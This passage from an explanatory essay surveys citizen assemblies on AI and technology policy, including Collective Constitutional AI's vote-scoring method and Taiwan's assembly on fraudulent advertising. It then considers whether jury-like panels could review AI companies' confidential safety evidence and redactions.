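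| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Samples meant to represent each country | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Random selection | Nine messages to officials |
| Taiwan's assembly on online information, 2024 | 447 | Volunteers from 200,000 random text messages, balanced to match the population | Contributed to a law on fraudulent advertising |
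| OpenAI's consultation on model behaviour, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | Online recruitment | OpenAI changed parts of its rules for models |

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked people to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, then favoured statements that every group supported by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in another scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One with 99% and 40% scored about 0.40, so a large majority could not simply outvote a minority.

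The public's principles and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. Researchers trained a model on each set, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias in nine social categories and did about as well on language and math tests. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules, but the exercise had little effect on products. Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from it for Claude 3, and in January 2026 replaced its list of principles with a long document written by its own staff.

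Taiwan's assembly had a greater effect. Participants discussed fake online advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities to sell fraudulent investments. They supported making platforms verify who was paying for the advertisements, and within months the legislature passed a law requiring this. The assembly probably succeeded largely because the government had organised it and already wanted to act. A company does not have a government's duty to explain why it rejects a panel's advice.

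### Could a citizens' panel see confidential evidence?

Participants in all of these exercises gave their views on values, using public information. None had to judge a company's secret evidence, but jurors already do this. In Waymo's 2018 trial against Uber over self-driving technology, the judge cleared the public from the courtroom during some testimony about trade secrets, but the jurors stayed. In American espionage trials, jurors can see classified documents without a security clearance.

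Letting randomly chosen people read AI companies' secrets may be less risky than it sounds. A juror is very unlikely to join a rival laboratory or remember a training method well enough to describe it to one. Jurors could read documents in a secure room without phones, and they would not need model weights or working attacks. Rivals or foreign governments might try to bribe jurors, so their names should stay private until they finish.

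Lay people would find it much harder to judge whether a powerful model is safe than to judge redactions, since METR's own experts disagreed about Anthropic's evidence. Juries cope with technical disputes by answering narrow questions after hearing both sides, and a panel could review redactions the same way. METR would argue that the public needs a passage, Anthropic would explain the harm from releasing it, and an independent expert would answer the panel's questions. The panel would decide whether the published version gives a fair impression of the whole. For example, it could have compared the sentence about acceleration in Anthropic's public risk report with the less certain private version without understanding how the company trains its models.

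Each California county has a civil grand jury of residents who usually serve for a year, swear an oath of secrecy, examine local government records and publish their findings. Officials must respond in writing within 60 or 90 days. These juries have no authority over AI companies, so legislators would have to create a similar body for them, with the power to demand documents. Before then, a company could agree to a trial panel, provided that it let someone else draw the names and promised to publish the verdict.
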